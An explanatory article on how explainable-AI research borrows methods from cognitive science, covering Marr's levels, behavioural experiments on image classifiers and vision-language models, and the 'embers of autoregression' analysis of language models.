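# Explaining AI systems with the methods and explanatory standards of cognitive science

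## Why AI systems are hard to explain, and how cognitive science explains minds

Explainable AI is research that develops methods for explaining what artificial intelligence (AI) systems do, why they do it and how. These methods are needed because of how engineers now build AI systems. Engineers choose a general design and collect data, and an automatic procedure called training uses these to produce the finished system. That system may reject a loan application or translate a contract, and often its makers cannot say how it reached its output.

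Cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists, has worked on a similar problem for about seventy years. Nobody wrote the human mind line by line either, and examining brain cells doesn't reveal a person's reasoning. Since 2017, several researchers have proposed that explainable AI should borrow from cognitive science's behavioural experiments, its ways of studying brains or its standards of good explanation. They disagree about which of these to use, and some of their colleagues doubt that any will work well for AI.

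### What a neural network is, and what its weights leave unexplained

Most of these systems are neural networks. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. For example, if a unit receives the values 3 and 2 over connections with weights 2 and −1, the sum is 3 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 4. One common rule changes negative sums to zero and leaves other sums unchanged, so the activation is 4. If the second weight were −4, the sum would be −2 and the activation would be 0. Activations pass to further units, usually through many layers, until the last layer produces the output. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

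Training sets the network's weights. A computer runs examples through the network, scores how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the score. A simple score is the sum of squared errors, L = Σ(yᵢ − g(xᵢ))², where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is the desired output and g(xᵢ) is the network's output. After many rounds, the network may do its task very well, even though no one has chosen the value of any individual weight.

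Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, follow the same pattern at enormous scale. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the steps in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a list of numbers, and successive layers adjust that list based on the surrounding text, so the list for "bat" loses its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The main training task is to predict the next token. Developers then train the model further, for instance on human ratings of its answers.

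An engineer can print out every weight in such a network, but this helps very little, partly because there are too many to read. Taylor and Taylor (2020), in *Artificial cognition*, point out that a reader with fifty years to live could not get through the full list of parameters (the numbers set during training, mostly weights) of some image-classifying networks. At one parameter per second, a person would read about 1.6 billion in fifty years, and language models have billions.

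Reading the weights faster would not solve this problem. In the small example above, when the sum is −2 the activation is 0, and a slight change to either input makes no difference, but when the sum is 4, the same change alters the output. A weight's effect therefore depends on everything else arriving at the unit, and the unit's own effect depends on thousands of others. As a result, Zednik (2019) notes in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, there is often no way to tell in advance whether altering one parameter will transform a system's behaviour or leave it looking the same. He adds that many networks come to represent abstract properties of their data that do not correspond to individual parameters. Explaining the behaviour requires knowing about those properties, which a list of weights does not identify.

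Keller and Eisenmann point out that engineers thoroughly understand the logic gates in a language model's hardware, that the software is a defined series of matrix multiplications, and that the developers wrote the training objective. Yet models keep showing abilities that nobody predicted from the design, the data and the objective. One reason is that the software is the same whatever the weights, even if they are random numbers, so a description of it cannot be used to distinguish a model that does algebra from one that produces gibberish.

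### Opacity is relative to a person and a time

Researchers call systems like these opaque, or black boxes. The most influential definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who had scientific computer simulations in mind. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes that knowledge impossible. Which elements are relevant depends on the person. For example, a step in a proof that one mathematician needs to see before accepting the theorem may seem too trivial to another to write down.

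Humphreys did not define "epistemically relevant element" precisely. When Zednik applied Humphreys's definition of opacity to AI, he specified that an element is relevant if a person can cite it to explain another step or the output. A system is therefore opaque only to a particular person at a particular time. A developer and a loan applicant may lack different knowledge about the same credit-scoring program, and either may later learn what they were missing. Zednik also takes "impossible" in the definition of essential opacity to mean impossible in practice, given limits on time, money and computing power, so better methods could reduce essential opacity.

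If "all" is taken strictly, a single missing element makes a process opaque, so nearly everything would be opaque to most people. A more workable version is that a system is opaque to a person who lacks the knowledge needed to explain its behaviour. More data need not supply that knowledge, as an example Humphreys borrows from the physicist Steven Weinberg shows. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of tape, but nothing on it would be marked as turbulence or temperature.

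These difficulties also arise outside computing. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) observes that opacity in Humphreys' sense was familiar long ago from the study of minds and societies. It gives the example that people can often track what goes into a process in their own brains and what comes out, but not what happens in between. Researchers who study the mind have had to decide what would count as explaining such a process.

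### Marr's three levels

The best-known answer came from David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision. In *Vision* (1982), he wrote, "You cannot understand stereopsis simply by thinking about neurons." Stereopsis is the perception of depth from two eyes. Marr argued that understanding an information-processing system requires asking three kinds of question about it, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

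The *computational* level concerns what the machine does and why. A cash register adds prices, and Marr insisted on a separate argument for why it adds them rather than multiplying them. He based that argument on what shoppers expect of a bill.

- Buying nothing should cost nothing, and buying nothing along with an item should cost the same as the item alone.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier should not change the total.
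- Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately should not change it either.
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund should leave a total of zero.

These are the rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses, and Marr says that together they define addition. That is slightly too strong, because a register that rolled over to zero at 1,000 would also obey all four. But the form of the argument still holds. We can explain why the machine adds by the job it has to do, without looking inside it.

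At the *algorithmic* level, we explain how the machine does this by describing how it represents the numbers and what procedure it uses to transform them. A register might use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry. The choice of representation matters a good deal to the procedure, even though the sum is the same. Binary digits would change the details, and Roman numerals would make adding much harder.

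The *implementational* level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. A child adding on paper and a transistor-based cash register may follow the same procedure but carry it out with different parts. Marr also gives the example of a machine built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that played unbeatable noughts and crosses.

Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had earlier counted four levels, treating mechanisms and the hardware that realises them as separate levels. His more important claim is that the levels constrain one another only loosely, so an explanation can fail because it is given at the wrong level. The afterimage that follows a look at a bright light is explained mainly by the physical machinery of the eye and brain. The Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, needs a different kind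 of explanation. A circuit with two stable states presumably produces the flipping, but few people would be satisfied by an account that never mentioned that the drawing fits two different solid objects.

Researchers apply the levels to neural networks in different ways. For Zednik, the implementational level is the hardware on which a network runs. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, place the network's units and weights there, as the counterpart of neurons. A study of what a group of units responds to can therefore count as algorithmic in Zednik's scheme and implementational in theirs. The difference is mostly one of terminology, but it can make two papers seem to disagree when they do not.

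### How scientists study a mind they cannot read

Marr's levels sort the questions. Researchers still need ways of answering them, and there are two directions from which to start.

A *top-down* method starts from behaviour and infers what produces it. Taylor and Taylor trace this tradition to 1868, when the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders used response times to separate stages of mental processing. He timed people who only had to react to a signal, then timed them on a task that also required them to choose between responses. The second task took longer, and he subtracted one time from the other to estimate how long the choosing took. This estimate assumes that adding the choice leaves the other stages unchanged. Top-down work typically relies on such assumptions because it infers the process from behaviour without observing it directly.

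A *bottom-up* method starts from the internal parts and works towards behaviour. In single-cell recording, a neuroscientist places a fine electrode next to one neuron in an animal's brain, shows the animal a series of images, and notes which ones make the neuron fire. This shows what the neuron responds to, but finding out what it contributes to seeing takes further work.

Either route can lead to a *cognitive model*, which *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?* (Budding and Zednik, 2024) describes as a scientific representation of the process behind a behaviour, usually in mathematical or computational form. Here the term refers to the scientist's model, although psychologists sometimes also use it for the picture of the world inside the head of the person under study. One example is the drift-diffusion model of simple decisions, such as whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right.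 A running total x starts at zero, and at each moment it changes by a steady amount v, the strength of the evidence, plus some random noise. The model's response is "right" when x reaches an upper limit a, and "left" when it reaches −a. A researcher can run the model and compare its choices and response times with those of real people. The researcher can also alter the model, for example by raising a, which makes decisions slower and more accurate. Roughly the same thing happens when an experimenter asks people to take care. Because researchers can run and alter the model, it makes predictions that may turn out wrong, which a verbal summary of the behaviour often does not.

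*Competence* is what a system is able to do, and *performance* is what it does under particular test conditions. The distinction matters for every experiment of this kind. A tired speaker who says "the keys to the cabinet is on the table" has made an error of performance. The speaker still knows how English verbs agree and would probably notice the mistake in a recording. Ku and colleagues apply the distinction to language models, where a failure may reflect the wording of the question or the method of scoring more than a missing ability. Success can also be misleading. Keller and Eisenmann report the worry that GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, did well on published psychological tests partly because the tests were in its training data.

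### How the proposal to borrow arose

Psychologists had used small neural networks as models of human thinking since the 1980s. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) at the AI company DeepMind instead used psychology to study the networks. Children tend to extend a new word to objects of the same shape rather than the same colour. The team tested image-recognition networks for the same tendency, using pictures from psychologists' studies of it. One network matched objects by shape in 68 per cent of cases, and in 97 per cent on a second set of pictures gathered from the web. More surprisingly, networks of identical design, differing only in their random starting weights, varied widely in the strength of this tendency. They classified images about equally well, so their accuracy scores did not reveal the difference.

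Two years later, a large interdisciplinary group called for a much broader science of how AI systems behave, modelled on the study of animals. Their paper, *Machine Behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), appeared in *Nature*. Its direct inspiration was the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Tinbergen asked of any animal behaviour what function it serves, what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual and how it evolved. Taylor and Taylor suggest that, for a machine, development might cover quirks of the training data, and evolution might cover the market forces and available hardware that favoured one type of algorithm over another. Rahwan and colleagues also wanted to observe AI systems "in the wild" as well as in the laboratory, for example by studying a news-ranking algorithm in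 use among its readers.

Zednik's paper of the same year borrowed a more abstract tool, Marr's levels. He thought that explainable AI had plenty of techniques but no agreed standard for judging whether they explained anything. He used Marr's levels as that standard and matched the questions at each level to the different people who ask them. Taylor and Taylor returned to experiments and proposed a new field, artificial cognition. They wanted researchers to state hypotheses in advance, expose them to refutation, and look for causes instead of correlations. In their example, it is not enough to tell a rejected borrower that the bank's system probably turned them down for low scores on a few variables.

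By 2024 the debate had reached language models. Budding and Zednik argued that researchers should borrow the cognitive model itself, and that some recent work on the inner workings of networks was already building such models, perhaps without intending to. Ku and colleagues then assembled a toolkit for language models with methods at all three of Marr's levels, drawn largely from their own research. The toolkit is a sign of how far the idea had come since 2017, but a collection of the proponents' own examples does not yet test whether the methods work better than the alternatives.

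Several positions have grown out of this history. Experimentalists such as Taylor and Taylor hold that controlled tests of behaviour can reveal how a system works without examining its internals. Others start from the task, and expect a system's training objective to predictably affect what it does well and badly. Researchers influenced by neuroscience record, switch off or replace the activity of a network's parts. Budding and Zednik want models constrained by both behaviour and internal structure, because they think neither is enough alone. Another view, which goes back to Zednik's 2019 paper, judges an explanation by whether it gives a particular person the knowledge they need. Sceptics doubt that cognitive science's methods transfer to AI. They argue that a test that is valid for people may measure something else in a machine, and that psychology, whose own theories are often weak, may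 have less to offer than AI researchers suppose.

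## Running psychology experiments on AI systems

Since Donders, psychologists have built detailed accounts of attention, memory and decision-making by controlling what people saw, recording what they did, and dropping the accounts that predicted the wrong behaviour. Taylor and Taylor argue that the same procedure should work on a neural network, since the experimenter only needs to control the input and record the output. They want to borrow the method, without claiming that networks think like people or that findings about people carry over to machines.

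Taylor and Taylor also think that researchers in explainable AI rarely state a hypothesis in advance and then try to prove it wrong. LIME, a popular explanation technique, makes many small changes to an image, measures how a network's answer changes, and displays the regions that affected it most. They applied it to a picture of a pug wrapped in a blanket, for which the network's best guess was "bath towel". A viewer might well accept the highlighted region as the reason for that answer, but LIME highlighted the same region for the network's fourth guess, "three-toed sloth". They criticize LIME less than its users, who tend to see what they expect in an after-the-fact explanation.

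### Why a benchmark score does not explain behaviour

AI researchers usually compare systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. Taylor and Taylor accept that engineers need benchmarks to build good products, but they object when some researchers infer from them that a team that can build a better system must understand it.

Suppose a team adds a new component to a network and also trains it for longer, and its score rises from 80 to 85 per cent. The score alone isn't enough to determine which change caused the rise. An experimenter would train two networks for the same length of time, one with the component and one without, because the two explanations then predict different results. Networks can also differ in ways their scores don't show, as Ritter and colleagues' image classifiers did.

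The objection is to the comparison. Accuracy is still worth measuring, and most of the experiments below use it. They differ from benchmarks because the researchers chose test items for which rival explanations predict different scores.

### From a pattern in behaviour to a change in the machine

Taylor and Taylor set out four steps, beginning with documenting how a behaviour varies. In one of their examples, Robert Geirhos and others tested three image-recognition networks on pictures distorted by noise. The networks' accuracy fell much faster than people's. Training a network on one kind of distortion helped it only with that kind, so a lack of practice with distorted pictures could not fully explain the gap.

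The next step is to infer a cause, using stimuli that differ only in the suspected cause. Taylor and Taylor did this with response times, much as Donders had. They tested MSDNet, an image classifier that can stop at an intermediate layer once its confidence is high enough, so it answers some images sooner than others. Its response times fell into five distinct groups, matching its five possible stopping points. It also took longer to classify objects in scenes where they did not belong. This is more a proof of principle than a discovery, since Taylor and Taylor already knew how the network was built, but it shows that an outside observer could have counted the stopping points by measuring response times.

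Researchers then look for the limits of the behaviour, often by making a stimulus gradually weaker until performance changes. Brandon RichardWebster and colleagues tested five face-recognition programs this way, using photographs with increasing blur, noise or loss of contrast. A deep network designed for faces did best in most conditions. Surprisingly, an older program with hand-designed feature detectors beat several other deep networks over a wide range of conditions, which an average score would have hidden.

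The last step is to change the machine and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Psychologists can rarely do this to people, and Taylor and Taylor regard it as the strongest test of an explanation. One team suspected that the poor eyesight of UNREAL, a learning agent in a simulated world, drew it towards large objects. Consistent with this, UNREAL learned more slowly to point at the left-hand object when the distracting object was large. The team then added a filter modelled on the fovea, the small central part of the eye with the sharpest vision, and performance improved. However, the filter might have helped for other reasons, so the improvement is fairly weak support for the original diagnosis.

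A more specific prediction gives a better test. Margaret Henderson and John Serences found that units in an image classifier responded disproportionately to horizontal and vertical lines, and suspected that the training photographs caused the preference. When they retrained the same design on rotated photographs, the preference rotated by the same amount, which is hard to explain any other way.

### What PilotNet steers by

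PilotNet is a neural network from the chipmaker Nvidia that steers a car using images from a front-facing camera. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) wanted to know which parts of the image determined the steering. They averaged the activations in each layer and combined these averages into a map of the regions with the strongest activity. The map highlighted lane markings, the bases of parked cars and the grass at the road's edge. These are sensible things to steer by, but strong activity at a lane marking does not prove that the marking affects the steering.

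To test this, Bojarski and colleagues divided each image in two. One part contained the highlighted pixels and a 30-pixel margin around them, and the other contained the remaining background. They then shifted pixels sideways under three conditions:

- only the highlighted part moved;
- only the background moved;
- the whole image moved.

For each size of shift, the researchers recorded the median change in steering across 200 images. If the map was right, moving the highlighted part should change the steering nearly as much as moving the whole image, and moving the background should change it little. If the map had picked out the wrong regions, moving the background should change the steering at least as much as moving the highlighted part.

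The map passed the test, because the steering changed in proportion to the shift of the highlighted part, by nearly as much as when the whole image moved, and shifting the background had a much smaller effect. Taylor and Taylor conclude that contours at ground level cause the changes in steering, which goes slightly beyond the evidence. The lane markings, the car bases and the 30-pixel margin all moved together, so the experiment shows only that the cause lies somewhere in the highlighted part. Testing whether PilotNet relies on the lane markings would require moving them on their own.

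### Shape against texture

In ordinary photographs, a cat has both a cat's shape and a cat's fur, so a correct answer does not show which cue a network used. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two cues with a program that repaints one picture in the surface pattern of another. One of their images has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such images from pictures that all four tested networks had classified correctly, so an answer of "elephant" could not be explained simply by a failure to recognize the original cat.

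People took the same test in a laboratory. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise that limited further processing. The participant then chose one of 16 categories. The instructions did not mention shape or texture.

Geirhos and colleagues calculated shape bias from the answers that matched one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

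Suppose a network classifies 100 of these images and gives 20 answers that match the shape, 60 that match the texture and 20 that match neither. Its shape bias is 20 ÷ (20 + 60), or 25 per cent. This measure excludes the 20 answers that match neither, so a system could have a high shape bias while recognising very few of the images. The researchers therefore also reported how often each system's answer matched either cue.

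People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. The networks ranged from 17.2 per cent for VGG-16 to 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22.1 per cent. These figures compare shape with texture. Ritter and colleagues found that their networks favoured shape, but they compared it with colour. The two results are compatible because a network can prefer shape to colour while preferring texture to shape. A claim about "shape bias" is therefore incomplete unless it names the cue that shape was tested against.

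All four networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in which texture alone is often enough to identify the object. To test whether this caused the preference, Geirhos and colleagues repainted the whole collection in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When they trained the ResNet-50 design on the repainted pictures, its shape bias rose from 22 to 81 per cent. They had made the cat-elephant images with different software, so the network could not have succeeded just by learning quirks of the test images.

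They also checked that the repainting had removed the texture cue by testing networks that can only combine information within small patches. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but only 10 per cent of the repainted ones.

Taylor and Taylor infer that the texture preference comes from the training pictures rather than the design. The retraining result supports this for ResNet-50, whose preference largely reversed while its design stayed the same. But the training pictures cannot explain everything, because AlexNet and VGG-16 learned from the same collection and one had more than twice the shape bias of the other.

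The retrained network also handled nearly every kind of distortion better than the original did, with blur the exception, even though it had not trained on any of them. This improvement makes sense if distortions tend to damage texture more than shape. In the earlier study, training on visual noise had not brought such general benefits. The four networks date from 2012 to 2015, so their scores are out of date, but the experiment's design could be used on any image classifier.

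### Visual search and counting

Psychologists also use errors to infer whether a system processes objects together or one at a time. In a classic task, people look for a target among distractors. A green circle among red circles seems to pop out, and people find it about equally fast however many red circles there are. A green L among red Ls and green Ts is harder to find because neither colour nor shape alone identifies it, and each added distractor slows the search.

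Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade proposed in 1980 that people detect single features across a whole scene at once, but must attend to objects one by one to combine their features correctly. When people are rushed, they sometimes combine features wrongly and report a red square after seeing a green square and a red circle. Psychologists call the difficulty of combining the right features the binding problem.

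In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. They tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on thousands of generated images with 4 to 50 distractors. When the target differed in a single feature, every model had perfect accuracy, regardless of the number of distractors. When the target was a combination of features, accuracy was about 90 per cent with five objects and fell substantially with more objects.

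Counting produced a similar limit. Accuracy was very high for one to five objects and dropped sharply for six or more. People can judge about four to six objects at a glance but have to count larger groups. Ku and colleagues also cite a separate 2024 study by Sunayana Rane, one of Campbell's co-authors, for this limit.

A general difficulty with larger numbers of objects would not explain the models' perfect scores when the target popped out. It also fits badly with their counting results, which were best when every object had its own colour and shape and worst when all the objects looked alike. Campbell and colleagues had predicted this order, reasoning that similar objects should interfere with one another if a model uses the same internal codes for them and processes them together.

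They then asked the models to describe whole scenes and counted the combinations of objects in each scene whose features could be confused. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle are one such combination, because a model that joins the features wrongly may report a yellow X. The models made the most errors in the scenes with the most of these combinations. In a separate test, GPT-4v identified all the features correctly in 85 per cent of problems when every object was in one image, and in 100 per cent when the researchers split the objects across several images.

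These results are good evidence that the models processed the objects in parallel and reused the same codes for features across objects. However, the search and counting prompts told the models to describe each object before answering, so their written output went through the scene item by item. Any parallel processing must have happened earlier, as the models took in the image, and the answers alone cannot show where. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) examined the internals of one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and traced binding errors to interference between the representations of objects that shared features. This agrees with the behavioural inference, at least for one fairly small model.

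In a later study of models from the same period, *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) asked models and 90 people which quarter of an image contained the target. GPT-4o found a digit of a different colour 85 per cent of the time, regardless of the number of distractors, but when it had to find a 2 among 5s of the same colour, its accuracy declined as distractors were added. Claude Sonnet 3.5 showed a much smaller gap between these two conditions, and Llama 3.2 90B did poorly overall. Not all the models, then, showed the human-like pattern.

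Burden and colleagues also gave GPT-4o extra training on the same-colour digits. Training on 100 examples improved it substantially, though not to the level of pop-out. The training images had at most 49 distractors, yet the improvement extended to images with up to 99. Campbell and colleagues had expected such training to help only by making a model give up the reuse of features, which would make it worse at handling new combinations. The larger images don't test that expectation, because they only add more distractors of a familiar kind. Changing the image can also help. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) reports that adding visual structure to the picture raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's search score in three-dimensional scenes from 0.80 to 0.86.

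Newer models have mostly overcome the original failure. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) tested several generations of models on finding a red T among red Ls and black Ts. The table gives their accuracy on images with 32 letters, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, answering directly | 90% |
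| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning first | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

The sharp fall in accuracy is therefore a finding about older and weaker models. It is less clear whether the newer ones still process objects in parallel, because written reasoning might compensate for interference. Wick counted the tokens that each model produced before answering, as a substitute for response time. GPT-5.5 used about five more tokens for each added letter when the target was present and defined by a combination of features, but almost no extra tokens when the target differed only in colour, which resembles the human pattern. However, extra reasoning cannot account for the whole improvement, because Claude Opus 4.8 was just as accurate while typically using about five tokens in total, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did fairly well without reasoning at all.

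Wick also reports a difference from people, who slow down more with each added item when there is no target because they have to check everything before answering "no". In the coloured displays, GPT-5.5's effort rose faster with each added item when the target was present, which Wick takes as a sign that the models do not search item by item before ruling a target out. But when the letters were all black, the same model's effort rose by 12.5 tokens per item without a target and 3.8 with one, the same pattern as in people. The difference may therefore depend more on the display than on how the model searches in general.

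The study also does not show whether the two newest models have overcome the counting limit. They counted correctly in at least 96 per cent of trials, but no trial had more than four targets, and the older models could already count that many. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, with 25 trials for each combination of conditions. That is enough trials to show that accuracy no longer collapses, but the finer patterns need to be replicated.

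### How testing a machine differs from testing a person

Machines are in some ways ideal subjects. Taylor and Taylor estimate that a psychologist can collect about 300 observations from one human participant, whereas fatigue does not limit how many can be collected from a machine. Researchers can also copy a machine exactly, retrain one copy and compare it with the original. They cannot do this with people, because a person who has practised a task cannot become a beginner again.

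Psychologists generalise from a sample of people because human brains have much the same structure, but there is no equivalent reason to expect networks with different designs to behave alike. Taylor and Taylor therefore recommend treating differences between systems as findings, rather than averaging them out as a psychologist might do with differences between people. In their own study of MSDNet, they treated their 62 scenes as the sample, so that the conclusion would cover how this one network handles similar new scenes.

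They also advised that researchers usually don't need to show a trained network the same stimulus twice, because it will respond identically. That was reasonable for the image classifiers of 2020, but chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so repeated trials are necessary again. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's estimates varied when researchers repeatedly asked it for the probability of the same event.

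Language models' training data may also have included the test, a concern that Keller and Eisenmann report about GPT-4. Generating new images by computer, as the visual-search researchers did, prevents a model from succeeding by recalling the answers, but the model may still have learned about the task in training.

The wording of a prompt can also change the results. Ku and colleagues describe a study in which language models chose between gambles. When the models reasoned step by step, their choices were almost completely rational. When they didn't, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities. Testing only one format or the other would have led researchers to quite different conclusions about the models' grasp of risk.

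Wick asked Claude Opus 4.8 whether an image contained a tilted bar. When every bar was vertical, the model was right in only 51 of 100 trials. When Wick asked whether there was a vertical bar and showed only tilted ones, it was right in 96. The gap may reflect how the model sees the bars, but Wick acknowledges that the change of word from "tilted" to "vertical" may also have contributed. Separating these explanations would take another experiment, with the same images and different questions.

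### Machine psychology and machine behaviour

Research that gives language models tasks from psychology is often called "machine psychology", a term associated with the AI ethicist Thilo Hagendorff. Ku and colleagues cite 2023 work by Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz as an early example. Researchers have since used tasks including word-association tests and stories about characters with false beliefs.

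This approach predates chatbots. In 2018, Kristina Gulordava and colleagues tested whether a language network had learned grammar or only which words tend to occur together. They used grammatical but meaningless sentences, like Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so familiar word combinations offered little help. The network still reliably predicted grammatical links between distant words in four languages.

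In other experiments, researchers try to infer how a model organises a subject. They ask it to rate the similarity of many pairs of items, then arrange the items in space so that similar ones lie close together. When people judge musical notes, similarity falls as the notes get further apart in pitch but rises again at the octave, and the best arrangement is a spiral. Ku and colleagues report the same for GPT-3, which was trained only on text. That text presumably included a good deal of music theory, so the spiral may reflect what people have written about notes.

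Human weaknesses can also suggest where to look for a model's weaknesses. Putting their reasoning into words makes people worse at some tasks, such as recognising a face among others that fit the same description. Ku and colleagues report that reasoning in words before answering also made language models worse at this task. Without the human finding, a benchmark designer would have had little reason to test for this.

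Rahwan and colleagues' programme of machine behaviour is broader than the work described above, and Taylor and Taylor place their own experiments within it. Tinbergen distinguished four questions one can ask about a behaviour, such as bison living in herds, and their answers are compatible. A bison may stay with the herd both because it finds company rewarding and because predators killed the loners among its ancestors.

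The same questions apply to the preference for texture. The retraining experiment traced the preference to the training pictures, which answers the question about development. The function of the preference is probably to help the networks score well on those pictures. An evolutionary answer might be that engineers kept the designs that did best in the annual ImageNet competition, whichever cue they used. The question about the mechanism inside the network remains open.

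Laboratory results may not hold in everyday use. Taylor and Taylor think realistic tests should be easier to arrange for AI than for people, because researchers can often reproduce a machine's real task exactly. Recorded road images come close to reproducing PilotNet's task. Reproducing the task of a news-ranking algorithm, an example from Rahwan and colleagues, would be much harder, because what the algorithm does next depends on how its readers respond.

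## Explaining behaviour from the task a system was trained to do

The visual-search researchers took their hypothesis from human psychology, but an experimenter who always does this will mostly look for human weaknesses and may miss the ones that only a machine has. Some cognitive scientists therefore take their hypotheses from the task a system was trained to do. Ku and colleagues point out that people understand this part of a modern AI system well because people wrote it.

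This is how Marr's computational level works, and in 1990 the psychologist John Anderson developed a similar approach called rational analysis. A researcher specifies a system's goal, environment and limitations, works out the best behaviour under those conditions, and checks whether the system behaves similarly. Biologists reason similarly about Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds each year and digs them up months later. It should need a good memory for places, and in tests of spatial memory it does outperform scrub jays, which depend much less on buried seeds.

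*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI. The goal is the training task, the environment is the training data, and the limitations come from the network's design. A language model's problem is then to predict the next word of Internet text within the limits of a neural network.

People use these models for jobs very different from the task they were trained to do, such as arithmetic and programming, and McCoy and colleagues expect this mismatch to cause problems. They compare these problems to human back pain, which biologists partly blame on a spine that evolved for walking on four legs. They call the resulting quirks "embers of autoregression", where autoregression means predicting each word from the ones before it.

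### Why a next-word predictor should favour probable answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Each coded message has one correct solution, and the method for finding it is the same whether the original sentence is ordinary or bizarre. McCoy and colleagues nevertheless predicted that language models would decode ordinary sentences better, and used Bayes' rule to explain why.

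Suppose that the model has to find the most probable output for a given input. Bayes' rule states that

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) ÷ P(input)

P(input) is the same for every candidate answer, so only the other two terms affect the ranking. P(input | output), the likelihood, is how probable this coded message would be if the candidate were the hidden sentence. P(output), the prior, is how probable the candidate is as a piece of text, before anyone looks at the message.

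A system with perfect knowledge of the cipher would assign a likelihood of zero to every wrong answer, so the prior would make no difference. But a network learns its likelihoods from examples, and these estimates are rarely exactly zero. For example, the hidden sentence might be "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and the network might assign a likelihood of 0.9 to this sentence and 0.01 to the same sentence ending in "own". If the "own" version is 1,000 times as probable in ordinary text, multiplying likelihood by prior gives a ratio of 0.9 × 1 to 0.01 × 1,000, or 0.9 to 10, which favours the wrong answer. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did make this mistake.

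By the same argument, accuracy should also be lower on tasks that are rare in the training text. The network has fewer examples of these tasks to learn from, so its likelihoods will be less accurate, which gives the prior more influence. Improbable inputs should lower accuracy less often, mainly when the model needs to have seen that particular input before.

According to a footnote in the longer first version of the paper, *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), the analysis describes the problem and the behaviour expected from a system that solves it, but the system might work quite differently inside. The analysis therefore does not imply that a language model actually multiplies a likelihood by a prior.

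### What the tests found

McCoy and colleagues tested five language models on 11 tasks. For the sentence tasks, they took 100 sentences from a news website, replaced some of the words with unlikely ones that kept each sentence grammatical, and then shuffled the words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and finally "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

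The table gives some of GPT-4's results. The first three rows vary the probability of the correct answer, and the last two vary how common the task is. The counting figures come from Ku and colleagues.

| Task | Probable answer or common task | Improbable answer or rare task |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51% (ordinary sentence) | 13% (shuffled words) |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% (ordinary sentence) | 53% (shuffled words) |
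| Counting letters | 97% (answer is 30) | 17% (answer is 29) |
| Joining letters into an acronym | 76% (first letters) | 3% (second letters) |
| Sorting words | 80% (alphabetical order) | 32% (reverse order) |

The counting result is odd because 30 letters should be slightly harder to count than 29, but writers use the number 30 much more often. To separate frequency from size more generally, McCoy and colleagues picked numbers that were at least twice as common as neighbours one or two away, and compared the models' accuracy on the two groups. The numbers in the two groups had the same average size, yet the models did much better on the common ones.

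The wrong answers are better evidence than the scores, because many things could make a task hard, but few would explain which mistakes a model makes. When the researchers changed one word of an ordinary sentence to an unlikely one with similar spelling, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the original, more likely word more often than the one actually in the message. With a shift of 10, which GPT-4 could hardly decode, it sometimes produced famous quotations. It decoded one message about a university professor as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". This fits the Bayesian analysis, because the prior largely determines the answer when the likelihoods are almost useless.

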